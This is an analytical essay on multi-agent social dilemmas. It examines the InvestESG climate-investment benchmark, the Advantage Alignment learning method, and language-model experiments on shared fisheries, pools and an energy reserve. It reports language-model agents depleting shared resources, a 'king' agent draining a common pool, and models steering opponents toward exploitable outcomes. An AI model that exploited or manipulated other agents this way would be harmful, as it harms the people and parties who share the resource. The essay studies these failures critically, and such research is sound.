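If mitigation effectiveness, λ, is zero, spending achieves nothing, and both the private and social gradients are negative. They stay negative for values slightly above zero. If λ is high enough, a company gains by mitigating alone, so at least one private gradient is positive. As λ rises between these levels, a private gradient therefore reaches zero for the first time. The corresponding social gradient is larger, so it is already positive at that point and stays positive if λ is slightly lower. At this lower value, no company gains by mitigating, but the group would gain if one did.

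The values of λ therefore fall into three zones. Mitigation is wasteful for everyone when λ is low, profitable for the group but not for the company that invests when λ is intermediate, and profitable for that company too when λ is high. The five-firm example from the beginning has the same three zones, with the benefit b in place of λ.

### The thresholds for one year

The proof gives no numbers, but the case of n identical companies that look one year ahead is easy to work out. Let each have capital K, and let x be the expected number of climate events this year without mitigation. A company that spends a share u expects to end the year with

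(1 − u)(1 + g)(1 − Lx)K,

where L is the share of capital lost in each event. Raising u slightly from zero costs the company 1 − Lx per unit, in proportion to (1 + g)K. It also lowers the expected number of events by Kt∑λₑμₑ per unit, where the sum runs over the three kinds of event, and each avoided event saves a share L. The company gains if

LKt∑λₑμₑ > 1 − Lx,

and the group gains if

nLKt∑λₑμₑ > 1 − Lx.

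The private threshold for effectiveness is thus n times the social threshold for any values of L, K and g. With five companies, the dilemma starts at the social threshold and ends at five times that level.

The effect of adding companies on the thresholds depends on whether they bring new capital. If they do, the social threshold falls and the private threshold does not change. If the same total wealth is split among more companies, the social threshold does not change and the private threshold rises. The second case matches the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which final risk rose when they divided the same starting wealth among more companies.

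Unlike the formulas above, those printed by Duque and colleagues leave L out of the benefit term. They drop it when they differentiate the expected loss, which should change by L times the change in the probability of an event. With L = 10%, the printed gradient makes the benefit ten times too large, so any threshold calculated from it would be ten times too low. The omission doesn't affect the signs the proof depends on as long as L is above zero. If L were zero, disasters would do no damage and no level of effectiveness could justify mitigation, but the printed formula would still show a benefit. The social gradient in the main text also squares each company's capital, whereas the derivation in the appendix multiplies the spender's capital by the beneficiary's. The two are equal when the companies are identical.

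### The window depends on the horizon

Some rough numbers show how wide the dilemma is and where it lies. The calibration assumed spending of $2.3 trillion a year, or $184 trillion over 80 years. Suppose that this much spending cuts the increase in each risk by four fifths, which means that λ is about 0.022 per trillion dollars. Suppose also that each event destroys 10% of capital and that five companies have $19.6 trillion each. Duque and colleagues multiply the original λ by a scaling factor α, so the thresholds can be stated as values of α:

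| Year of spending | Benefits counted | Group gains if α is above | Company gains if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 1 only | 340 | 1,700 |
| 25 | Year 25 only | 13 | 66 |
| 50 | Year 50 only | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | Years 1–100 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The first three rows use the formulas above and hold capital constant. The last row measures the effect on expected capital at the end of the century. The ratio between the thresholds is five in every row, but the thresholds fall by a factor of almost 5,000 from the first row to the last. They fall because the risk that mitigation can prevent is tiny in the first year and grows every year, and because money spent once keeps lowering the risk for the rest of the century.

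Whether a given α makes the game a dilemma therefore depends on how far ahead the companies look. At α = 1, spending in the first year looks wasteful for everyone if only that year counts, but over the century it is profitable even for a company that acts alone. On these numbers, a company that refuses to spend at α = 1 would be short-sighted, like the companies at b = 1.5.

The table also shows a slip in the formal result. According to the main corollary as printed, some spending in the dilemma zone raises the group's wealth in every year, but the argument establishes this only for the year in which a private gradient first reaches zero. In the example, private gradients turn positive at an α of 0.36 or lower, while raising the group's wealth by the end of year 1 requires an α of 340. A dilemma zone still exists, because one such year is enough.

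Above the upper threshold, self-interested companies start to mitigate, which is why Duque and colleagues say that there is "no strong dilemma", but the companies still stop too early. The return on further mitigation is inversely proportional to the square of 1 + λU, where U is total spending so far. A company stops when its own return no longer covers the cost, while a planner continues until the combined return to all n companies no longer covers it. Selfish companies therefore leave roughly √n times as much of the added risk in place as a planner would. In year 50 at α = 70, with no earlier spending and only that year's benefits counted, the companies would leave about 68% of the added risk and a planner about 31%. Similarly, in the climate example, each country acting alone cut 10% of its emissions, while the planner wanted a 100% cut.

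The upper threshold is therefore the point where companies begin to protect themselves, but free-riding continues beyond it. The loss from free-riding shrinks as α rises further, because protection becomes so cheap that even selfish companies buy nearly all they need.

### Why α = 70?

Duque and colleagues trained ten sets of PPO agents at each of four values of α (1, 50, 70 and 100) to find a setting where the dilemma shows up in the full game. At 70, agents with different ESG incentives ended up with clearly different wealth and mitigation, and markets with ESG-conscious investors became richer. The pattern at 100 was similar but less distinct, so they chose 70 and named the resulting version α-InvestESG.

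This procedure picks the value at which the expected effect is easiest to see. It doesn't show where the dilemma zone begins or ends, because no values between 1 and 50 were tested with five companies.

A separate experiment had only one company and one investor, with three runs per value of α. Total mitigation rose sharply at an α of about 30. A single company has nobody to free-ride on, so its private and social gradients are the same, and Duque and colleagues take this as the point where the gradient changes sign. If they are right, the result can be converted into thresholds for five companies, because each threshold is inversely proportional to capital. The answer depends on how much capital the single company had, which isn't stated:

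| Capital of the single company | Social threshold for five companies | Private threshold for five companies |
|---|---|---|
| $98 trillion (all wealth in the default economy) | 30 | 150 |
| $26 trillion (one company's $10 trillion and one investor's $16 trillion) | 8 | 40 |

The chosen value of 70 lies inside the dilemma zone in the first case and above it in the second.

The figure of 30 is also suspiciously high. On the assumptions used above, a company with $26 trillion that discounts profits as the training did (δ = 0.99) should start mitigating at an α of about 2. This threshold stays below 4 for any loss per event between 1% and 10% of capital, and would stay below 15 even if the calibration spending only halved the increase in risk. So the trained company probably passed up mitigation that was in its own interest over a wide range of α. One possible cause is that PPO, with the settings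 used here, gives an unexpected gain 20 years after an action less than a third of the weight of an immediate one, unless the agent has already learned to predict it.

The proof doesn't establish that α = 70 produces a dilemma either. It shows that a dilemma zone exists in the simplified model, but not which values of α fall in it. In the example, 70 would be below the point at which some company gains by mitigating alone only if each climate event destroyed less than about 0.06% of capital. This private threshold may be higher in the full game, where profit-seeking investors can leave a company that spends on mitigation. But the proof assumes that investors don't leave, so it can't show how much higher.

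### What α = 70 does to the climate

Spending enters the risk equation only through the product λU, so multiplying λ by 70 lets a seventieth of the money have the same effect. About $33 billion a year then achieves what took $2.3 trillion in the original calibration. Hou and colleagues cite an estimate that the world already spends more than $1 trillion a year on climate finance. With α = 70, that would be 30 times what the 1.5 °C scenario requires.

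At that price, a single company could pay the whole $33 billion for everyone, which is 0.17% of its initial $19.6 trillion. Even if each event destroyed only 1% of its capital, preventing half of the roughly 0.65 extra events a year would save the company about twice what it spent.

As in Cleanup, each company would still rather have another one pay, but it would pay itself rather than leave the job undone. This is a poor match for the problem Duque and colleagues say they want to capture, in which self-interested parties have no adequate reason to act. It is closer to the situation Bilal and Känzig describe for the United States and the European Union, where a large party gains by acting alone.

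The recalibration thus removes the only parameter that tied the cost of mitigation to an outside estimate. This may be acceptable in a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms, which is useless if every algorithm gets the same result, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about climate policy. And if the incentives at α = 1 were hidden by the learners' shortsightedness, raising α doesn't correct that shortsightedness. It makes mitigation so effective that even agents with a short horizon detect its benefits.

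Other experiments could have tested this without changing the climate calibration. One is to compute a planner's policy at α = 1 and measure how much more wealth it produces than the learners' policies do. Another is to show the agents the probability of climate events, which led to more mitigation when Hou and colleagues tried it.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque and colleagues used α-InvestESG to test Advantage Alignment, a learning method that several of them had introduced earlier. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account that the others are also learning and tries to influence what they learn.

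Reinforcement learning commonly judges an action by its advantage, meaning how much better the agent does after taking it than it would on average from the same situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage with

own advantage + βδ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (sum of the others' current advantages),

where β sets the strength of the second part. In the InvestESG experiments β was 0.2 and the discount factor in this formula was 0.9, so the product of the two sums is multiplied by 0.18.

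Suppose that an action lowers a company's reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 2 in total. PPO would make the action less likely. If the company's recent advantages add up to 5, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.18 × 5 × 2 = 0.8, and the company learns to do it more often. If they add up to −5, the adjusted advantage is −2.8, and the company learns to avoid the action even more strongly than under PPO. An agent therefore learns to help the others only after things have gone well for it.

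*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) derives this rule from two assumptions about the other agents: they try to maximise their own return, and they choose an action more often the more they expect to earn from it. An agent that bases its treatment of others on their past interactions changes which actions bring them higher returns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 16 rounds, trained agents came close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors couldn't exploit them.

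An agent can also use its influence over other learners to benefit itself at the group's expense. Segura et al. (2026) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that language models could steer their opponents toward exploitable outcomes in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and could also improve joint results in cooperative games.

### More wealth from less mitigation

At α = 70, without ESG incentives, the Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than all the PPO agents, including those with ESG-conscious investors. They also spent the least on mitigation, and final climate risk was about the same. The Advantage Alignment companies shared the cost of mitigation and spent almost nothing except when risk was rising. Investment was spread fairly evenly among them. The PPO companies spent erratically throughout the century, and wealth became concentrated in a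 few of them.

Duque and colleagues describe the selfish agents as investing *excessively*, whereas one would expect them to spend too little on mitigation if free-riding had caused their shortfall.

In InvestESG, final risk depends only on the total spent on mitigation by then, so better timing can't explain why the two groups reached the same final risk with different amounts of spending. Less spending must leave a higher risk, but the difference can be too small to see when spending is high. If 1 + λU is 50 in the last year, the probability of at least one climate event is 49.8%. If it is 100, the probability is 48.9%, and the lowest possible value is 48.0%. Roughly doubling the spending therefore lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. The PPO agents apparently spent well past the point where more mitigation was worth its cost.

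The timing of spending affects wealth. A dollar spent early protects the companies for more years, but it takes a larger share of a smaller economy and loses the growth it would have earned. The companies also have to coordinate on who spends and when. If any one of them can afford to protect all five, several may pay at once. Such overspending is a coordination failure, and it is plausible in a game that resembles Cleanup.

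Random exploration may add to it. The PPO agents draw their spending from a normal distribution around a learned average, and training rewards them for keeping some randomness. Spending can't go below zero, so random variation around a low target produces unintended mitigation. But the Advantage Alignment agents get the same reward for randomness, so this can't explain the whole difference.

### When everyone is paid for the total

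Removing the conflict of interest is a more direct way to separate free-riding from other failures. Duque and colleagues gave each PPO agent the sum of all agents' rewards, so no agent had a reason to free-ride. They tried this with independent learners and with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which agents estimate future reward using information about the whole game during training.

With the default five companies and three investors, agents trained on summed rewards always settled on outcomes below the best that Duque and colleagues observed. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of companies and investors together while keeping initial capital the same, with ten runs per setting. Agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two of each, while agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached about the same high level of wealth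 in every larger group tested, up to ten agents.

The poor results of agents with identical interests are the study's clearest evidence that learning itself falls short, because free-riding can't explain them. Duque and colleagues suggest that as the group grows, it becomes harder for each agent to learn which part of the total reward resulted from its own actions. How much of the selfish agents' shortfall comes from learning is unknown, because nobody has computed the true price of anarchy for α-InvestESG.

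The success of ESG incentives at α = 70 doesn't settle the question either. An ESG-conscious investor rewards a company right after it mitigates, while the climate benefit arrives over decades. The incentive could help because it compensates the company for benefits that go to its rivals, or because it rewards the company sooner than the climate benefit would. Guilt and envy had the same two effects on the agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

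Duque and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why Advantage Alignment does better than summed rewards, even though both take account of the others' gains. Early in training, agents improve faster than their estimates of what they will earn, so they keep earning more than expected. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, and each agent gives positive weight to the others' gains. If βδ times that average equals 1, the agent in effect learns from the sum of all agents' gains. As the estimates catch up, the average falls to zero and this weight disappears. The early push toward cooperation may keep agents from settling into selfish habits. Willis and colleagues found something similar when they skipped the stages of training in which such habits form.

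This account explains why the agents might avoid a bad outcome, but not why a temporary and partial concern for the total should work better than a permanent and complete one.

The comparison between the methods also has confounders. All companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one neural network, and all investors shared another, while each PPO agent had its own. Duque and colleagues say that sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable and PPO worse, so they compared the best version of each. But companies that share a network can easily come to behave alike, which may explain some of the equality in their size. The methods also differed in the number of updates per batch of experience. All training stopped after 70 million simulated years because performance fell beyond that point, so the agents may not have kept the reported policies if training had continued.

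### Would one company gain by stopping?

Whether free-riding is a real obstacle in α-InvestESG depends on how a selfish company would fare among the Advantage Alignment agents. Duque and colleagues don't report testing this, for example by retraining the fifth company on its own profit while keeping the other agents' policies frozen.

If the fifth company learned to stop mitigating and became richer at the others' expense, the good outcome would depend on how the companies were trained. Real companies would then need a reason to adopt that kind of training, or a rule that had the same effect. The method also requires each agent to know, while it learns, how every action affected the others' prospects, and competing companies normally don't know this.

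If the fifth company couldn't do better, the good outcome would probably be an equilibrium that selfish learners had failed to find. The price of stability would then be close to 1, even if worse equilibria raised the price of anarchy, and the companies would need help coordinating more than different incentives. The 2024 paper proves that Advantage Alignment doesn't move agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached, but this doesn't establish whether the agents in α-InvestESG had reached one.

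## Language models sharing a renewable stock

When agents learn by trial and error, as in InvestESG, a bad outcome may only mean that training failed to find a better one. Language models can read the rules before they act. Several experiments give them a shared stock simple enough that one can work out in advance what a self-interested player should do.

### GovSim and the temptation to take everything

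*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, which many later studies build on. In its fishery version, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but a stock below 5 tons never recovers. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per copy, indefinitely.

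Suppose four agents take 10 tons each. The fifth can also take 10 tons every month, which is worth 10/(1 − δ), or take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the fishery. The grab is better if

60 > 10/(1 − δ), or δ < 5/6.

The threat of punishment helped in the fish war but makes no difference here, because taking the whole stock leaves nothing to withhold as punishment. Taking a little extra is less tempting than taking everything. Each ton taken above the limit reduces next month's stock by two tons, so taking an extra ton is worthwhile only if δ is below 1/2.

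A planner would also empty the lake if δ were below 1/2, since 100 tons now would be worth more than 50 tons a month. Five agents therefore have a conflict of interest when δ is between 1/2 and 5/6. With n agents, the upper boundary is n/(n + 1), so fifty agents would need a δ above 0.98. Above the upper boundary, restraint is an equilibrium, but so is everyone taking as much as they can, because nobody can save fish that the others are about to take. At δ = 0.95, restraint is worth 200 tons to each of five agents, compared with 20 tons if they all take as much as they can.

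A known end date has a similar effect to a low δ. Without discounting, taking 60 tons at once beats taking 10 a month if fewer than six months remain. An agent would do even better by waiting until the last month to grab, but the others can plan to do the same. A ton left for the last month becomes two, of which each agent can expect only a fifth, or 0.4 tons. So each agent does better to take the ton a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every month before that, back to the first.

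GovSim instructs each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months", without giving an end date. An agent that takes this literally has a δ well above 5/6, so self-interest doesn't force it to overfish.

Most of the models overfished anyway. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all now old, in the fishery and two equivalent scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Many of the others used up the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units instead of a possible 120. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely confirmed these results.

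Part of the problem was that the models didn't work out the consequences. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a harvest without group discussion, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone harvested more than a stated amount extended survival by an average of four months. The reminder didn't change anyone's payoff, but it gave every agent the same number to aim for, so it may have helped them coordinate as well as calculate. Removing the discussions raised overuse by 22%.

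In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents play GovSim without talking and varied only how they reasoned. Some agents predicted what the others would do and chose the best response. The rest worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then took their own share. The second method raised total gain from 207 to 400 under the same payoffs, which suggests that poor coordination caused much of the loss.

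The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents that they were on good or bad terms with each other. In 10 of 12 comparisons, groups of three on good terms managed the fishery reliably better than groups on bad terms. However, telling agents they were on good terms helped some models and hurt others, compared with saying nothing about their relations.

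### Writing laws, and obeying a king

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in the same fishery write their own laws. The agents wrote each law as a short program, saw a preview of its effects, and voted on it. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive, so the group needed 35. In the easiest version, the lake could renew 50 units per round. In the harder versions, it shrank until it could renew only 32.5 or 28, so demand was 1.08 or 1.25 times peak renewal.

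Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per setting. In the easiest version, laws raised the share of communities that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.21). GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run with or without laws. With laws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from three successful runs out of five to all five, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from none to four. In the hardest version, laws raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%, or one run out of forty.

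In the hardest version, a renewal of 28 units feeds exactly four of the five agents, so restraint in fishing can't save everyone as it could in an ordinary social dilemma. Without savings from elsewhere, one agent has to leave or the community starves. Everyone could still gain from agreeing in advance to draw lots, since a one-in-five chance of removal is better than near-certain starvation.

The agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Across all versions, only 1.6% of removal laws passed when the preview named who would be removed. When Rehm replayed votes on one such law, it passed 8% of the time if the ballot named the member to be removed and 55% if the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Extended reasoning raised success in the hardest version to 27.5%, always by reducing membership. A starting treasury of 100 units raised success by the same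 amount, usually without removing anyone.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) instead gave one agent more power than the others. Four agents shared a $120 pool that doubled after each round, up to its original size, and knew the game would last twelve rounds. An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B preserved the pool in every run. Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much of the remainder as it liked. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run, but GPT-5 never did, and its runs lasted an average of 3.8 rounds.

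This apparent exploitation usually harms the king too. Suppose the other three take $15 each and leave $75. A king who takes all of it earns 75/3 = 25 once. A king who takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. Taking everything gains 5 now and gives up 20 in every later round. Doing so benefits the king only in the last round, if δ is below 0.2, or if the king expects the others to deplete the pool first.

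GPT-4o's king came close to this plan. In the runs that Borah examined, it took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75, explaining that there was no future left to protect. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of the remainder in the first round. The same model scored 100% on a separate test of choosing sustainable amounts, so knowing the sustainable amount was evidently not enough to make it take that amount.

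### A reserve with adjustable scarcity

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an energy-reserve simulation designed to show when depletion begins and whether self-interest explains it. Four copies of a model play electricity users who generate a surplus by day and need power at night. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh and needs 10 kWh, including 3 kWh of flexible use that can be switched off. If they switch nothing off, each user is short by 2.75 kWh a night, and the group by 11 kWh.

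The agents can cover the shortfall from a shared reserve with a capacity of 60 kWh, which starts half full. A reserve at level S with capacity K renews each day by

rS(1 − S/K).

Renewal peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. Agents can also contribute some of their daytime surplus. If their requests at night exceed what is available, each agent receives the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the utility at a high price. Heavy use gradually reduces the reserve's capacity, as it does a battery's.

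The experimenters kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only r. Peak renewal was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, so demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. The first two settings, where demand does not exceed peak renewal, therefore show whether the instructions themselves make agents drain the reserve.

Even at 1.2, scarcity doesn't force a collapse. Demand exceeds peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night, and the four agents have 12 kWh of flexible demand between them. If each switched off 0.46 kWh, renewal would cover the rest.

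Each agent was instructed to maintain its own supply "for as long as the run lasts" and warned that heavy use would reduce future capacity for everyone, but was not asked to cooperate. Each run lasted 24 rounds, and each model played ten runs per setting.

### The two benchmarks

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner and self-interested agents would do under the same rules. They assigned a cost of 1 to each kWh bought from the utility and 1/2 to each kWh switched off. A policy consisted of three constant fractions: the share of surplus to contribute, the share of flexible demand to switch off, and the share of the remaining need to request from the reserve.

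For the planner, they tried these fractions in steps of 0.05 and chose the policy that gave the lowest total discounted cost when all four agents followed it. In the other benchmark, which they call open access, each agent minimises only its own cost. To calculate it, they start with a few policies and find an equilibrium among them, in which agents may mix policies at random. They then search for a policy that would do better against that equilibrium, add it and solve again, until the search finds no substantial improvement. These agents look ahead, unlike those in the older theory of open-access fisheries.

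The outcome measure is the reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve falls short of half its capacity at the end of each night. Nights above that level count as zero, and a reserve that was always empty would score 1. When demand was 0.8 or 1.0 times peak renewal, all gaps were zero except for one of 0.005 for Gemini. The results under scarcity were very different. In the last column, both renewal and demand are higher, but their ratio is still 1.2:

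| Model or benchmark | Demand 1.1 × renewal | Demand 1.2 × renewal | 1.2 ×, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Self-interested, δ = 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| Self-interested, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve nearly empty. The agents bought almost all of their power from the utility in the second half of the run, as a result of their earlier withdrawals.

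At δ = 0.95, the benchmark agents preserve the reserve even though each considers only its own costs. At 0.90, they deplete it under scarcity, much as the language models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, and that self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. They add that the comparison doesn't measure an internal discount factor, and that limited planning, poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same depletion.

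In the first two columns of the benchmarks, the planner also preserves the reserve at δ = 0.90, while self-interested agents deplete it. If 0.90 were the agents' true discount factor, the depletion would come from a conflict of interest and the dilemma would be real.

### Impatient, or not looking ahead at all?

For four agents that each store all their surplus, switch nothing off, and take whatever they still need from the reserve every night, the published equations give gaps of about 0.36, 0.58 and 0.72 in the three columns. Grok-4.3's gaps were 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717. In the middle setting, these agents would empty the reserve in round 14, and Grok emptied it in round 14.3 on average.

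In the first two columns, self-interested agents with δ = 0.90 have almost exactly the same gaps as agents that never look ahead, so those settings can't distinguish a discount factor of 0.90 from zero. The fast-renewal setting can, because a self-interested agent with δ = 0.90 would save much more. In that setting, all three models had gaps more than three times as large as that agent's. Grok behaves more like an agent that simply meets tonight's demand than like an impatient optimiser.

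The same simple agents would also have left no gap in the two settings without scarcity. Each agent's battery starts with 2.5 kWh, so the agents draw very little from the reserve on the first night, which gives the reserve a head start that lasts the rest of the run. Good results in those settings show that the instructions don't cause needless waste, but they are not evidence of foresight.

GPT and Gemini didn't follow this simple rule. GPT requested less from the reserve in the first twelve rounds and didn't empty it until about round 20. Gemini requested more, which was possible only if it stored less of its surplus privately, but it didn't empty the reserve until about round 17. Both models limited their requests somewhat or contributed to the reserve, but not enough to keep it from running out.

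### How secure is the self-interested benchmark?

The equilibrium is approximate because the calculation stops when its search finds no policy change that would raise an agent's payoff by more than 5%, and the search may miss some changes. The published path of the reserve is calculated from the average of the equilibrium policies, and it can differ from the average of the paths that those policies produce when played.

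A more important limitation is that the benchmark's policies are constant. Without power from the reserve, an agent is 2.75 kWh short each night. Buying that power costs 2.75, while switching off the same amount of flexible demand costs only 1.375. An agent with a constant policy can't start switching off demand only once the reserve is empty, so running out appears to cost it more than it has to.

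A rough calculation for demand at 1.2 times renewal shows how much this matters. If all four agents save, each pays 0.23 a round for switching off 0.46 kWh. If nobody saves, the reserve is empty after about 14 rounds. If only one agent refuses to save, it lasts about 35 rounds. That agent therefore does better by saving if δ³⁵ × 2.75 > 0.23, or δ > 0.93, assuming that it buys the missing power. If it can switch off demand instead, the boundary is 0.95. The other boundaries follow in the same way, leaving out wear on the reserve:

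| Choice | Must buy the missing power | Can switch off demand once the reserve is empty |
|---|---|---|
| The group gains by saving | δ > 0.84 | δ > 0.88 |
| An agent saves if the other three do | δ > 0.93 | δ > 0.95 |
| An agent saves the reserve alone if nobody else helps | δ > 0.92 | δ > 0.97 |

The first column agrees well with the published benchmark, in which depletion disappears between 0.93 and 0.94. The second is closer to what the models did. The agents could economise when they had to. After its reserve ran out, Grok bought only 28 kWh in total, but it would have had to buy about 110 kWh if it had switched nothing off.

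With that option, δ = 0.95 lies on the boundary between a social dilemma and a coordination game. The claim that self-interest would preserve the reserve at 0.95 therefore depends on restricting agents to constant policies. The case is stronger at 0.99, where agents care almost equally about all future rounds and an agent would save the reserve even if nobody else helped.

Restricting the planner to constant policies also affects its result. A planner that could change its policy over time would let the reserve fall slightly below half. With δ = 0.95, it would leave another kWh in the reserve only if that kWh produced a return of about 5% per round. The return is zero when the reserve is half full and reaches about 5% when the reserve is about 8% or 9% below half. GPT's gap of 0.132 under mild scarcity is therefore weak evidence of bad management, but the restriction can't explain the empty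 reserves in the other cases.

### What the agents could not know

The agents didn't know how long the run would last. A chance that the run will end lowers the discount factor an agent should use, just as an outside risk of disaster does. A patient agent that expects about ten rounds should act as if δ were 0.90, and one that expects twenty should act as if it were 0.95. Agents could therefore have depleted the stock early because they guessed that the run would be short. If they had known that it would last 24 rounds, each agent's interest would have conflicted with the group's. If only one agent never saved, the run would have ended long before the reserve ran out, but the group would still have gained by saving.

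The agents also couldn't talk to each other. Each saw the current reserve and the expected renewal but no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't tell directly whether the reserve was falling. It could have worked this out from its instructions, which stated that all four users had the same role. Four shortfalls of 2.75 kWh add up to 11 kWh, which is more than the renewal of 9.17 kWh. But it couldn't know whether the others would save, and it had no way to reward or punish them.

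GovSim gives agents a record of catches and a chance to talk. Adding each feature separately to the energy reserve would show whether the problem was mistrust or a failure to notice the decline. Another test would be to have one model make all four users' decisions, like the single owner of the five firms.

### More reasoning, and stronger models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the setting with demand at 1.2 times renewal, but let the models reason for longer. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could be chance. Grok's hardly changed, going from 0.576 to 0.581, the same result as taking whatever it needed every night. Longer reasoning doesn't change the payoffs, so incentives alone can't have forced most of Gemini's original depletion. The extra reasoning may have improved Gemini's understanding of renewal, or made each copy more confident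 that the others would save too.

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap models, and all three are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results can't establish how today's best models would manage the reserve. Greater ability alone may not be enough, however, since copies of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 still stripped the orchard in OpenSocialJax.
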